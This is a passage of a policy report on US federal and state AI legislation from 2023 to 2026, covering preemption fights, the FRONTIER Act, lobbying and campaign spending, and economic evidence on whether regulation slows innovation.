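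The letter also pressured Schumer, whose plan for comprehensive legislation had ended in a list of topics for committees. A Democratic majority would take control of the Senate's schedule from Thune and replace Cruz as chair of the committee that held most of the AI bills.

The election improved Democrats' bargaining position but would not let them pass a law alone. With 56 Senate seats, they would need four Republicans to end debate on an ordinary bill. They would also need either Trump's signature or, to override his veto, at least 11 Republican senators and two thirds of the House.

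On the day of Hickenlooper's letter, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported. The revision would make federal rules a minimum, as ARI had wanted, and let states keep stronger laws. Companies would still face different duties in any state that went further.

That takes away most of what Republicans and the industry were getting from the trade. It may be a sound opening position, since Trahan can offer preemption again later in exchange for tougher federal duties. But the July bill attracted three Republican sponsors partly because it promised one national standard, and Trump has little reason to sign a safety law that lets California add to it.

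In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again asked for a pause and a ban. Democrats were also turning to the subject, as the Associated Press reported on 4 December in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). H.R. 9925 will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, with or without preemption.

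## How the arguments shaped the bills

Nearly every sponsor of an AI proposal promised both safety and American leadership, so it is hard to tell from speeches what either argument achieved. Changes to a proposal's text are better evidence, especially when the same sponsors made them after hearing objections. The table compares the main proposals. Its second column shows the argument that supporters of each proposal relied on most, which is partly a matter of judgement.

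| Proposal and sponsors | Main argument | What triggers coverage | Duties before and after release | Enforcer and penalty | Effect on state law | End date and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing framework, 2023 (Blumenthal, Hawley) | Guardrails | General-purpose models such as GPT-4; high-risk uses | Before: get a licence. After: report incidents | New oversight body and private lawsuits; no penalties set | Not its aim | Never became a bill |
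| S. 3312, 2023 (Thune, Klobuchar) | Combined | How a company uses the system | Before: assess risks, self-certify. After: update reports, fix faults | Commerce Department; $300,000 or twice the product's value | Not its aim | Passed committee; expired January 2025 |
| S. 4178, 2024 (Cantwell, Young) | Combined | The developer volunteers | Voluntary tests | None | Not its aim | Testing programme limited to seven years; passed committee; expired January 2025 |
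| Senate roadmap, 2024 (Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds, Young) | Combined | Left to committees | None binding | None | None | No frontier law followed |
| California SB 1047, 2024 (Wiener) | Guardrails; House opponents used the innovation argument | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Before: test, take reasonable care. After: audits, incident reports | State attorney general; 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 | Was itself a state law | Vetoed |
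| S. 5616, 2024 (Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan) | Guardrails, as national security | More than 10^26 operations, plus broad or weapons-related abilities | Before: evaluate, notify, face a possible veto | Commerce Department; $1 million a day, ten years in prison | Not its aim | Expired January 2025 |
| Moratorium, 2025 (House Republicans, Cruz) | Innovation | State laws on AI or automated decisions | None | In the Senate version, loss of broadband money | Ten-year ban on enforcement | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
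| SANDBOX Act, 2025 (Cruz) | Innovation | The company asks for a waiver | Before: agree how to limit risks. After: report harm | White House science office and agencies; loss of the waiver | None | Programme limited to 12 years; no committee vote |
| S. 2938, 2025 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Guardrails | More than 10^26 operations | Before: take part in federal tests with no pass mark | Energy Department; at least $1 million a day | None | Programme limited to seven years; no committee vote |
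| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 (Obernolte, Trahan and four others) | Combined | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties by revenue and spending | Before: publish a framework and a model report. After: audits, incident reports | Commerce Department and state attorneys general; usually up to $1 million a day | Blocks state rules on three subjects | No end date; still in committee |

### What the innovation argument changed

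If the innovation argument shaped the guardrails bills, later versions should have higher thresholds, more voluntary measures, expiry dates and titles about American leadership. Some evidence supports each of these predictions, but most of it has another possible explanation.

Hawley and Blumenthal wrote two of the proposals. In 2023 they named GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence. Their 2025 bill covers only models trained with at least 10^26 operations, which GPT-4 had apparently not reached, and it replaces the licence with a test that nobody can fail. Both changes address the complaint that rules would burden too many companies, but the complaint may not explain them. Biden's order had made 10^26 the standard figure a month after the 2023 framework appeared, and Hawley had always doubted that an agency would work. Because the threshold is fixed, the bill would also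 cover more models each year.

The two 2026 versions of the Obernolte–Trahan bill show the argument's influence more clearly, because the July bill reserves licensed verifiers for much larger companies than the June draft did. A developer that earned $1 billion and spent $2 billion on AI each year would have needed a verifier under the draft but would need only an auditor under the bill. One sponsor, the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, said the bill recognised that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But the July bill also added a power for the government to stop a dangerous model in an emergency, including one from a mid-sized company.

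On voluntary standards, the Senate Commerce Committee narrowed one bill and broadened another at its July 2024 markup. It removed safety from the AI Safety Institute's listed functions in S. 4178 and widened the definition of significant risk in S. 3312. Cruz opposed S. 4178 despite the change.

Both sides proposed measures with expiry dates, including Cruz's sandbox and the Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme. Cruz cut the preemption moratorium from ten years to five to satisfy Blackburn, a critic of the measure, but there is no clear case of opponents forcing an end date onto a guardrails bill.

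The bills' titles are an even worse guide to their content. The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act had some of the harshest penalties in the table, while the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act relied on voluntary participation. Sponsors probably chose such names to reassure Republicans and the industry, but by 2026 some saw less need to. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June became the FRONTIER Act in July, and its full name begins with "Frontier Risk Oversight".

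### What the guardrails argument changed

The guardrails argument left clearer marks on preemption, because supporters kept rewriting their proposal:

1. House committee, May 2025: a ten-year ban with narrow exceptions.
2. House floor, May 2025: a further exemption for criminal penalties.
3. Cruz and Blackburn, June 2025: five years, with exemptions that included children's online safety and people's voices.
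4. Trump's order, December 2025: a planned law sparing state rules on child safety, data centres and government purchasing.
5. House draft, June 2026: three years, for model development only, with federal duties added.
6. FRONTIER Act, July 2026: no end date, but only three subjects.
7. Trahan's revision, November 2026: states may keep stronger laws.

The exemptions closely match the objections. Blackburn had complained about children and musicians, and the June 2025 compromise named both, though its "undue" burden test might have made the exemptions ineffective. Other factors also shaped the bills, including the Byrd rule in 2025 and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections shortly before Trahan's revision.

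Warnings about catastrophe did not win an exemption for frontier safety laws such as California's SB 53 in any of the first six versions, and by 2026 those laws were the main target. Advocates instead won an offer of federal duties to replace them. Republicans had good reason to leave child safety laws alone, because those laws already had voters and victims behind them. The frontier laws were newer and less familiar to voters, which made them easier to trade away.

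Events could also produce new demands. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, wanted new wording on containment after an incident that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He hoped for a markup in September, but the committees took no recorded action.

### Where party mattered

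Support for federal rules did not divide neatly by party. Every federal bill in the table that would have imposed binding duties on companies building or deploying AI had sponsors from both parties. The most one-sided proposals had narrower support. Republicans wrote the moratorium, Cruz found no co-sponsors for his sandbox bill, and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, introduced his ban on superintelligence with a House Democrat. Some politicians also took positions not expected of their party. Hawley wanted tougher rules than many Democrats did, Lofgren fought California's safety bill, and Colorado's Democratic governor supported the moratorium.

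Party was a better predictor of lawmakers' views on bias. Cruz and Lofgren disagreed about it, even though both doubted the warnings of catastrophe. Party also mattered for proposals to block state laws without replacing them, which came almost entirely from Republicans, though many other Republicans disliked the idea.

Members' trust in the executive branch depended partly on who ran it, and a bill that gives officials wide discretion will look safer to the party that expects to appoint them. Under Biden, Cruz warned that even a voluntary standards body would lead to heavy regulation. Under Trump, he proposed letting a White House office overrule agencies on whether to waive rules, and Democrats objected to an "AI Czar". Either side could justify its change of emphasis, because advising on standards and waiving rules are different powers.

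### What Congress enacted

Congress passed some AI legislation between 2023 and 2025, mostly in the annual defence authorisation acts. The act for fiscal year 2024 provided for rewards to people who find flaws in AI models used by the Pentagon. The act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, created a Pentagon committee to prepare for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, and restricted American investment in some Chinese technology. Members could treat these provisions as national security measures, and no provision required private developers to test frontier models before public release.

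The main exception to this military focus was the Take It Down Act of May 2025. *President Signs the TAKE IT DOWN Act*, an announcement from Americans for Responsible Innovation (Etienne), called it the first major law on harms from generative AI. It covers both real and AI-generated intimate images, and punishes threats to publish them as well as publication, according to Fortune (2025).

The campaign for the act began with teenage victims, as TIME (2025) reported. The House passed it 409 to 2, and both opponents were Republicans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Congress passes Take It Down Act to combat deepfakes* (2025). The Senate passed it unanimously.

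Supporters of the Take It Down Act could name the victim, the offender and the remedy. Advocates of frontier rules, by contrast, were warning mainly about disasters that had not happened through 2025, and they disagreed over whether to use licences, tests or lawsuits. The argument that regulation would slow innovation also had little force against the bill, because the Act did not require developers to change how they trained models. Critics instead objected that its language was too broad and could lead to censorship.

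The sponsors also avoided a fight over state powers. Nearly every state already had a law against sharing intimate images without consent, and 30 explicitly covered sexual deepfakes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Penalties varied and prosecution was uneven, so Congress could add a national rule without asking any state to give up its own law.

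But a visible harm and a narrow bill were not enough to get a law passed. The Senate had also passed the Take It Down Act unanimously in the previous Congress, but the House never voted on it. In 2025, Melania Trump supported the bill, and the president promised in an address to Congress to sign it. The three election bills that a Senate committee approved in May 2024 were also fairly narrow, and two dealt directly with AI-made political content, but none became law. Members had a personal stake in campaign rules, which probably made agreement harder.

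The R Street Institute drew a similar lesson about narrow bills from Congress's long failure to pass a general privacy law. Both parties wanted one, but they could not agree on preemption or liability, and the same disputes now affect AI. Obernolte and Trahan may have been trying to avoid this problem when they took their stand-alone bill from a 269-page draft, a length reported in Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

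### Votes, leaders and committees

The Senate's 60-vote rule, the most familiar explanation for why bills fail, explains much of the history of preemption. Republicans used the budget process to avoid the rule, and later offered federal duties partly because they needed Democratic votes. Leaders may also have declined to schedule bills they expected to fall short of 60 votes.

The rule does not explain what happened in the House, where a simple majority is enough. In 2024 a House committee approved a bill to put the AI Safety Institute into law, but the full House never voted on it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found the same pattern two years later, when none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Speaker Mike Johnson could keep a bill off the floor by not scheduling a vote, so his warnings about smothering innovation mattered more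 than similar warnings from an ordinary member.

Committee rivalry is a weaker explanation for why the bills stalled. Cruz's Commerce Committee never voted on the testing bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, who had led the Judiciary hearings on AI, but Cruz's own sandbox bill made no more progress there. A chairman can block a bill more easily than he can build support for one. Framing doesn't fully explain the outcomes either, since the sponsors of the two bills made nearly opposite arguments and got the same result.

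### Lobbying

The number of people lobbying on AI grew very quickly. In *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists who reported working on these issues | 1,332 | 3,570 |
| Share of all federal lobbyists | 11 percent | 26 percent |
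| Organisations they represented | Just over 300 | More than 1,000 |

Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the 2025 total when the study counted a lobbyist once for each client. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

Lobbying spending also rose. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* reports that OpenAI spent nearly $3 million on federal lobbying that year and that Anthropic spent $3.1 million, up more than 330 percent. Minkin (2025) calculated for the campaign group Issue One that eight large technology companies spent $36 million in the first half of 2025, while Congress was considering the moratorium.

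Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that this surge "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but their figures cannot show that. The study counted any lobbyist with at least one mention of AI in a year, even one who might have spent most of that year on taxes, and it did not record which side anyone took. Lobbying was also flat until 2022 and rose as Congress took an interest in AI, so part of the increase was probably a response to proposed rules.

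Some of the lobbying was in favour of rules. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and AI safety standards were among the subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Companies also failed to get several things they wanted. The moratorium failed despite what Minkin describes as heavy backing from big technology companies, as did the 2024 bills to protect the AI Safety Institute, which OpenAI and other leading developers had endorsed.

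Lobbying is more convincing as an explanation for the absence of strict duties, because a company that wants no law only needs Congress to delay. Lobbying might also subtly shape what members assume about AI, as Leach argued using evidence from the Judiciary hearings. Disclosure figures cannot confirm or rule that out.

### Campaign money

The AI industry's political spending came too late to explain most of Congress's record up to 2025. Leading the Future, the largest network, began in August 2025, after the Senate had rejected the moratorium. It consists mainly of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate the spending with candidates. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its rival, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, also leads Public First's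 Democratic arm.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The writer Molly White tracks the election filings of the two super PAC networks on her site Citation Needed.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, $25 million together | Anthropic, $20 million to the parent group; Anthropic employees, about $3.2 million to the super PACs |
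| Election spending in the filings | $37.3 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races, by late October |
| For Democrats | $10.3 million | $15.6 million |
| For Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Against Democrats | $8.2 million | None |
| Against Republicans | None | $0.8 million |

These figures come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*. They leave out some of the money because both networks include nonprofit groups that need not disclose their donors. Leading the Future said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public First's parent group claimed to have raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

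Much of the spending went to one race. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for the House. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry defeated a particular critic without electing an opponent of regulation. The loss may therefore have done less to deter other politicians from writing safety laws.

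The networks probably had less influence than their win records suggest. By the time of an article published by Rep. Lieu's office, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries. But a group can raise its success rate by supporting people who are likely to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) documents this strategy in the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Sledge found shortly before the election that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest amount spent on one of these races was $4.8 million, which Leading the Future's committees used to support a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost.

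Those results do not clearly show what voters thought of frontier rules either. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes much of the voters' anger to data centres, and a voter can oppose a nearby data centre without having any view on model testing.

Money can also influence politicians who never become targets, if they avoid a subject for fear of attracting a well-funded opponent. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors were evidently willing to take that risk in an election year. It is harder to tell how many others stayed silent for that reason, because neither chamber has held a floor vote on frontier rules since Leading the Future began.

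## Does regulation slow innovation? The evidence behind the claims

The innovation argument in Congress depends on the claim that rules will reduce investment and invention, and the combined argument depends on the claim that rules will make people trust AI more and therefore use it more. Economists have tested the first claim on European privacy and labour laws. They found that regulation can reduce innovation, especially in small firms, but these findings are weak evidence about rules for a few very large AI developers. There is much less evidence on the second claim. Frontier safety laws themselves are still new, since California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026.

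### Investment after Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which JD Vance criticised in Paris, has applied since May 2018. Companies that handle the personal data of people in the European Union must protect it and let people see, correct or erase it. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's global revenue.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman measured the GDPR's effect on young technology companies in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*. They counted venture capital deals from January 2014 to April 2019 and compared the change in Europe with the change in the United States, treating the difference as the law's effect. They found 26.1 percent fewer monthly deals in Europe relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The gap was 34 percent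 for early-stage deals. It was largest in the first six months, and part of it lasted for the next six.

This method assumes that the American and European markets would otherwise have moved together, so an American boom could be mistaken for a European slump. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, dealt with much of this problem by also comparing industries that rely heavily on personal data with those that do not. In the data-heavy European industries, financing rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 percent in relative terms. This is fairly good evidence that the law deterred some investors.

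Some opponents of regulation claimed a larger fall. In November 2018, six months after the law took effect, *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, put the fall at more than 50 percent. It cited an early version of the Jia study.

### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2 percent. Because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, those never released probably included some that people would have liked. The study estimated that consumers' benefit from apps would eventually fall by 32 percent.

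Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 the company announced that it would start removing apps that developers had not updated, and on one day in March 2018, two months before the law applied, its store lost more than 116,000 apps. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, saw no similar drop.

The reply casts serious doubt on the figure of one third, but it does not show that the law had no effect. Google was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules, and it may have enforced those rules more strictly because the GDPR was coming. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed.

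### A large cost for data, a small cost for firms

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, said in a speech published as *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025) that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20 percent for European firms. Data is a small part of most firms' costs, so the increase in their total costs would be much smaller.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) examines the effects of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. After the law took effect, European firms stored 26 percent less data than comparable American firms and used 15 percent less computing. The paper estimates that the GDPR made data 22 percent more expensive but raised total production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, with software firms at the top of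 that range. Larger firms faced smaller increases. The study excludes multinational companies and does not account for effects on innovation or benefits to privacy.

The evidence from the GDPR applies only partly to frontier AI. The GDPR affects more than 20 million firms, and its clearest damage was to new consumer businesses with little money. The frontier bills mostly exempt such businesses and do not regulate personal data. However, Jia and his colleagues suggested that investors held back partly because nobody knew what regulators would accept as compliance. A law that requires "reasonable care", as SB 1047 would have, could cause the same uncertainty, even for a company that can easily afford lawyers.

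### French firms with 49 employees

The frontier bills have thresholds, and a threshold can itself discourage growth. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied French rules that apply once a company reaches 50 employees. The company must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of its payroll, form a health and safety committee, and take on several other duties. A firm with 49 employees therefore has a reason not to invent something that would make it grow.

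Researchers combined tax and patent records for 182,347 firms from 1994 to 2007. Larger firms were generally more likely to hold a patent, but the share dipped just below 50 employees. Firms near the threshold might have differed in other ways, so the researchers also examined how firms responded when foreign demand for their products rose. Exporting manufacturers usually patented more, but the response was much smaller among those with 45 to 49 employees.

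Using an economic model, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules worked like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent. That would lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The estimate does not include the benefits to workers. The decline was confined to minor improvements, with no clear drop in the most frequently cited patents. The researchers argue that a firm willing to cross the threshold wants an invention big enough to justify the cost.

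An AI developer could similarly stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations to stay under the usual threshold of 10^26. Its decision would depend on how the cost of compliance compared with the value of a better model.

### Compliance costs and a training budget

Under President Biden's executive order, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required developers of the most advanced models and owners of the largest computing clusters to report to it every quarter. Rinehart (2025) reviewed estimates of the rule's burden in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The department estimated that the rule would cover at most 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours each. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups said this was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency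 payments company suggested a cost of between $570,000 and $815,500 a year for each company.

Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer. Their first-year estimates were 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. One was below the official figure for this rule and another was close to it, though Rinehart took the exercise as a sign that official estimates are too low. The exercise also didn't measure actual compliance time.

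For comparison, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of a model that just reaches the threshold at around $100 million. The first two rows below assume that lawyers do all the work at $100.61 an hour, a wage Rinehart quotes from a Californian assessment.

| Estimate for the reporting rule | Yearly cost | Share of a $100 million training run |
|---|---|---|
| Official: 333 hours | $33,500 | 0.03 percent |
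| Highest chatbot estimate: 1,140 hours | $114,700 | 0.11 percent |
| Highest estimate from the payments executive | $815,500 | 0.82 percent |

SB 53 requires more work than a quarterly report. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* lists a yearly review of the framework and a confidential channel for employees' concerns, in addition to the framework itself and the model reports. If all this cost ten times the highest figure in the table, it would come to about $8 million. That is about 8 percent of the training run, but less than 2 percent of the $500 million in annual revenue at which California's heavier duties begin. The share of training costs should also fall as models become more expensive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives training costs of $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4, and cites a forecast that later generations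 would cost $1 billion and then $10 billion.

Delay could cost a developer far more than paperwork does. A company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in about $123 million every 90 days, the length of the review in Mitt Romney's 2024 bill. It could keep selling its older models during the review, so it would not lose all of that, but even a tenth would be many times the highest estimate in the table. The cost objection is therefore much stronger against prior approval than against SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, neither of which makes a developer wait for permission.

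### The 17 percent figure and the state patchwork

A much higher estimate often appears in these debates. The App Association (2025), a trade group, cited an EU-funded study to warn that compliance makes up 17.22 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) also gives "up to 17%" as one estimate for the EU's AI Act. The original calculation compared about €29,000 of compliance work with a system that cost €170,000. It assumed that the system was high-risk and that the company was not already doing any of the required work. The percentage may be a fair warning for a small firm in that position, but it barely applies to a frontier developer, for which €29,000 would be about 0.03 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run.

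Laws that cover many businesses can be expensive in total even when each business pays little. Rinehart cites an official estimate that new risk assessments under California's privacy law would take each business 120 hours, at a cost of $6,768. If all 52,326 businesses under that law had to do them, the assessments would cost $354 million in the first year.

Most estimates of the cost of the patchwork of state AI laws concern broad laws such as Colorado's, which addresses discrimination, not catastrophic risk. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output because of its law, but that projection was made before the law was due to take effect. An App Association official quoted by S&P Global conceded that "the full economic impact remains uncertain".

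The number of bills is a poor measure of the regulatory burden. State legislatures were considering more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026), but only 150 became law in 2025. For a frontier developer that already complies with SB 53, New York's RAISE Act mainly adds registration and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, which the developer could meet everywhere. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's regulators can write further rules themselves, whereas California's definitions change only if the legislature acts, and this difference may matter more later.

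### Bradford's explanation of Europe's lag

Ted Cruz and others treated Europe's weak technology industry as proof that regulation slows innovation. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe lags mainly for other reasons. The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) listed her article among the documents for a hearing on 21 May 2025, the day before the House passed the moratorium.

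Bradford begins a summary of her case with the size of the market. Amazon could sell English-language books to a whole continent, while a European bookseller faced many languages and sets of national rules. European start-ups can often raise their first money at home but have to turn to American investors to grow. Harsh bankruptcy laws make failure costly, and rigid labour laws make companies cautious about hiring. The United States also attracts more foreign talent, and immigrants founded or co-founded 55 percent of its billion-dollar start-ups.

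The timing supports her argument, since European digital rules were not much stricter than American ones until about 2010, and Europe had produced no equivalent of Google or Amazon by then. She also notes that European regulators have mostly enforced the GDPR against American companies, with little sign that those companies became less innovative. Tal Zarsky, a law professor who reviewed the article for Jotwell, found these arguments intriguing but thought each could be countered. One possible answer is that Google can absorb a fine that would ruin a start-up. Another is that newer rules may have worsened a lag that began for other reasons, and the venture capital studies suggest that the GDPR did some harm of this kind.

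Draghi accepted much of Bradford's diagnosis, including the divided market, and added high energy prices. But he called for a "radical simplification" of the GDPR and a pause in the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as health and infrastructure. He was less critical of the rules closest to the American frontier bills. He said the AI Act's codes of practice, which most major developers had signed, had helped to clarify developers' responsibilities.

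Two of the causes Bradford cites, labour law and bankruptcy law, are themselves regulation, so her argument does not show that regulation is harmless. The French study supports her on labour law. Her point about divided markets also supports replacing 50 state AI laws with a single national one, but it does not support the 2025 moratorium, which offered no national rules.

### Would rules cost America its lead over China?

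The United States produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, China 15 and the European Union three, according to Draghi. Thierer, in *EU-Style Regulation Begets EU-Style Stagnation*, warned that new mandates could compromise America's lead over China, and CEPA's *On AI and Tech, the US Must Avoid Europe's Mistakes* credits light regulation for American success. Both argue from the contrast with Europe, so Bradford's objections apply to them too.

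China does not fit this argument well because it regulates AI strictly. Since August 2023 it has required companies to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many chatbots to the public. These rules are largely meant for political control, and China might have done better without them. But it still produced five times as many large models as the European Union, so strict rules before release do not by themselves keep a country from competing.

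The claim also needs a number, which lawmakers rarely gave. Suppose that American developers are nine months ahead and a law delays the release of every new model by three months. The lead in released products would shrink to six months but would not keep shrinking with each new model, because developers can train the next model while they wait to release the last one. It would shrink further only if the delays left companies with less money for research or drove away investors. That is possible under a slow licensing system but much less likely under a law that requires reports and audits.

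Some safety rules might even protect the lead. SB 1047 and Romney's bill would both have required developers to guard their models against theft. A rival that stole a model's parameters could catch up immediately without paying for the training.

### Do safety rules make people use AI?

The combined argument involves two steps. Rules have to make people trust AI more, and that trust has to make them use it more.

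Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, argue that regulation is the foundation of innovation, and cite aviation as an example. In 1959 a passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. The chance in the United States and Europe is now about 1 in 29 million, and they attribute the improvement to increasingly strict rules. Better engines and navigation must also have contributed, and the figures measure safety rather than why people fly. Still, the example shows that an industry can grow very large under strict regulation.

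Surveys find that many people distrust AI, but some use it anyway. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 66 percent said they used AI regularly, but only 46 percent were willing to trust it. ChatGPT also gained a huge number of users without any federal law requiring safety tests. Hospitals and banks may be more cautious than individuals because they are liable for mistakes, so the argument that regulation increases adoption by building trust is more plausible for them.

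Measured behaviour after the GDPR is also inconclusive. The Oxford researchers report that app downloads rose by about 16 percent between late 2017 and late 2018, which is consistent with the law having made people more willing to use apps. But app use was already growing, and the researchers did not try to isolate the effect of trust. Janßen and colleagues found that newer apps had more users each, which they attributed to higher costs keeping less popular apps off the market. They expected total app use to fall by 30.6 percent in the long run.

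Draghi said that European firms were adopting advanced technologies at nearly the American pace, though from a lower base. Most of the AI Act's duties had not yet taken effect, so that pace cannot show whether they will encourage or discourage adoption.

### What Americans say when pollsters ask

Polls can show whether people would accept slower innovation in exchange for rules, though not whether rules actually slow it. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technology and national security, surveyed more than 3,000 American adults. Eighty percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Nine percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

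This question is better than one about whether people want AI to be safe, because it includes the drawback of slower development. But it does not specify how much slower. It also combines AI safety with data security, which has wide support of its own, and respondents may take "maintain" to mean that the rules already exist.

Pew Research Center asked about 5,400 adults a different question in August 2024 and found a smaller majority. Fifty-eight percent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. Unsure respondents did not have to pick a side in either survey, so the gap between 80 and 58 percent is probably due in part to the wording.

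Two polls about SB 1047 show a much larger effect. The Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, commissioned a poll that described a proposal to make companies test AI models for safety risks, and 77 percent of Californians supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told poll respondents that it would create a new state agency and could expose small start-ups to fines of tens of millions of dollars. Only 28 percent supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it. The Chamber's description was misleading, since the bill's cost thresholds would have exempted nearly all small start-ups. The Center's description omitted the penalties and any possible harm to innovation. Few voters knew the bill well enough to correct either description, so their answers depended heavily on which one they had just heard.
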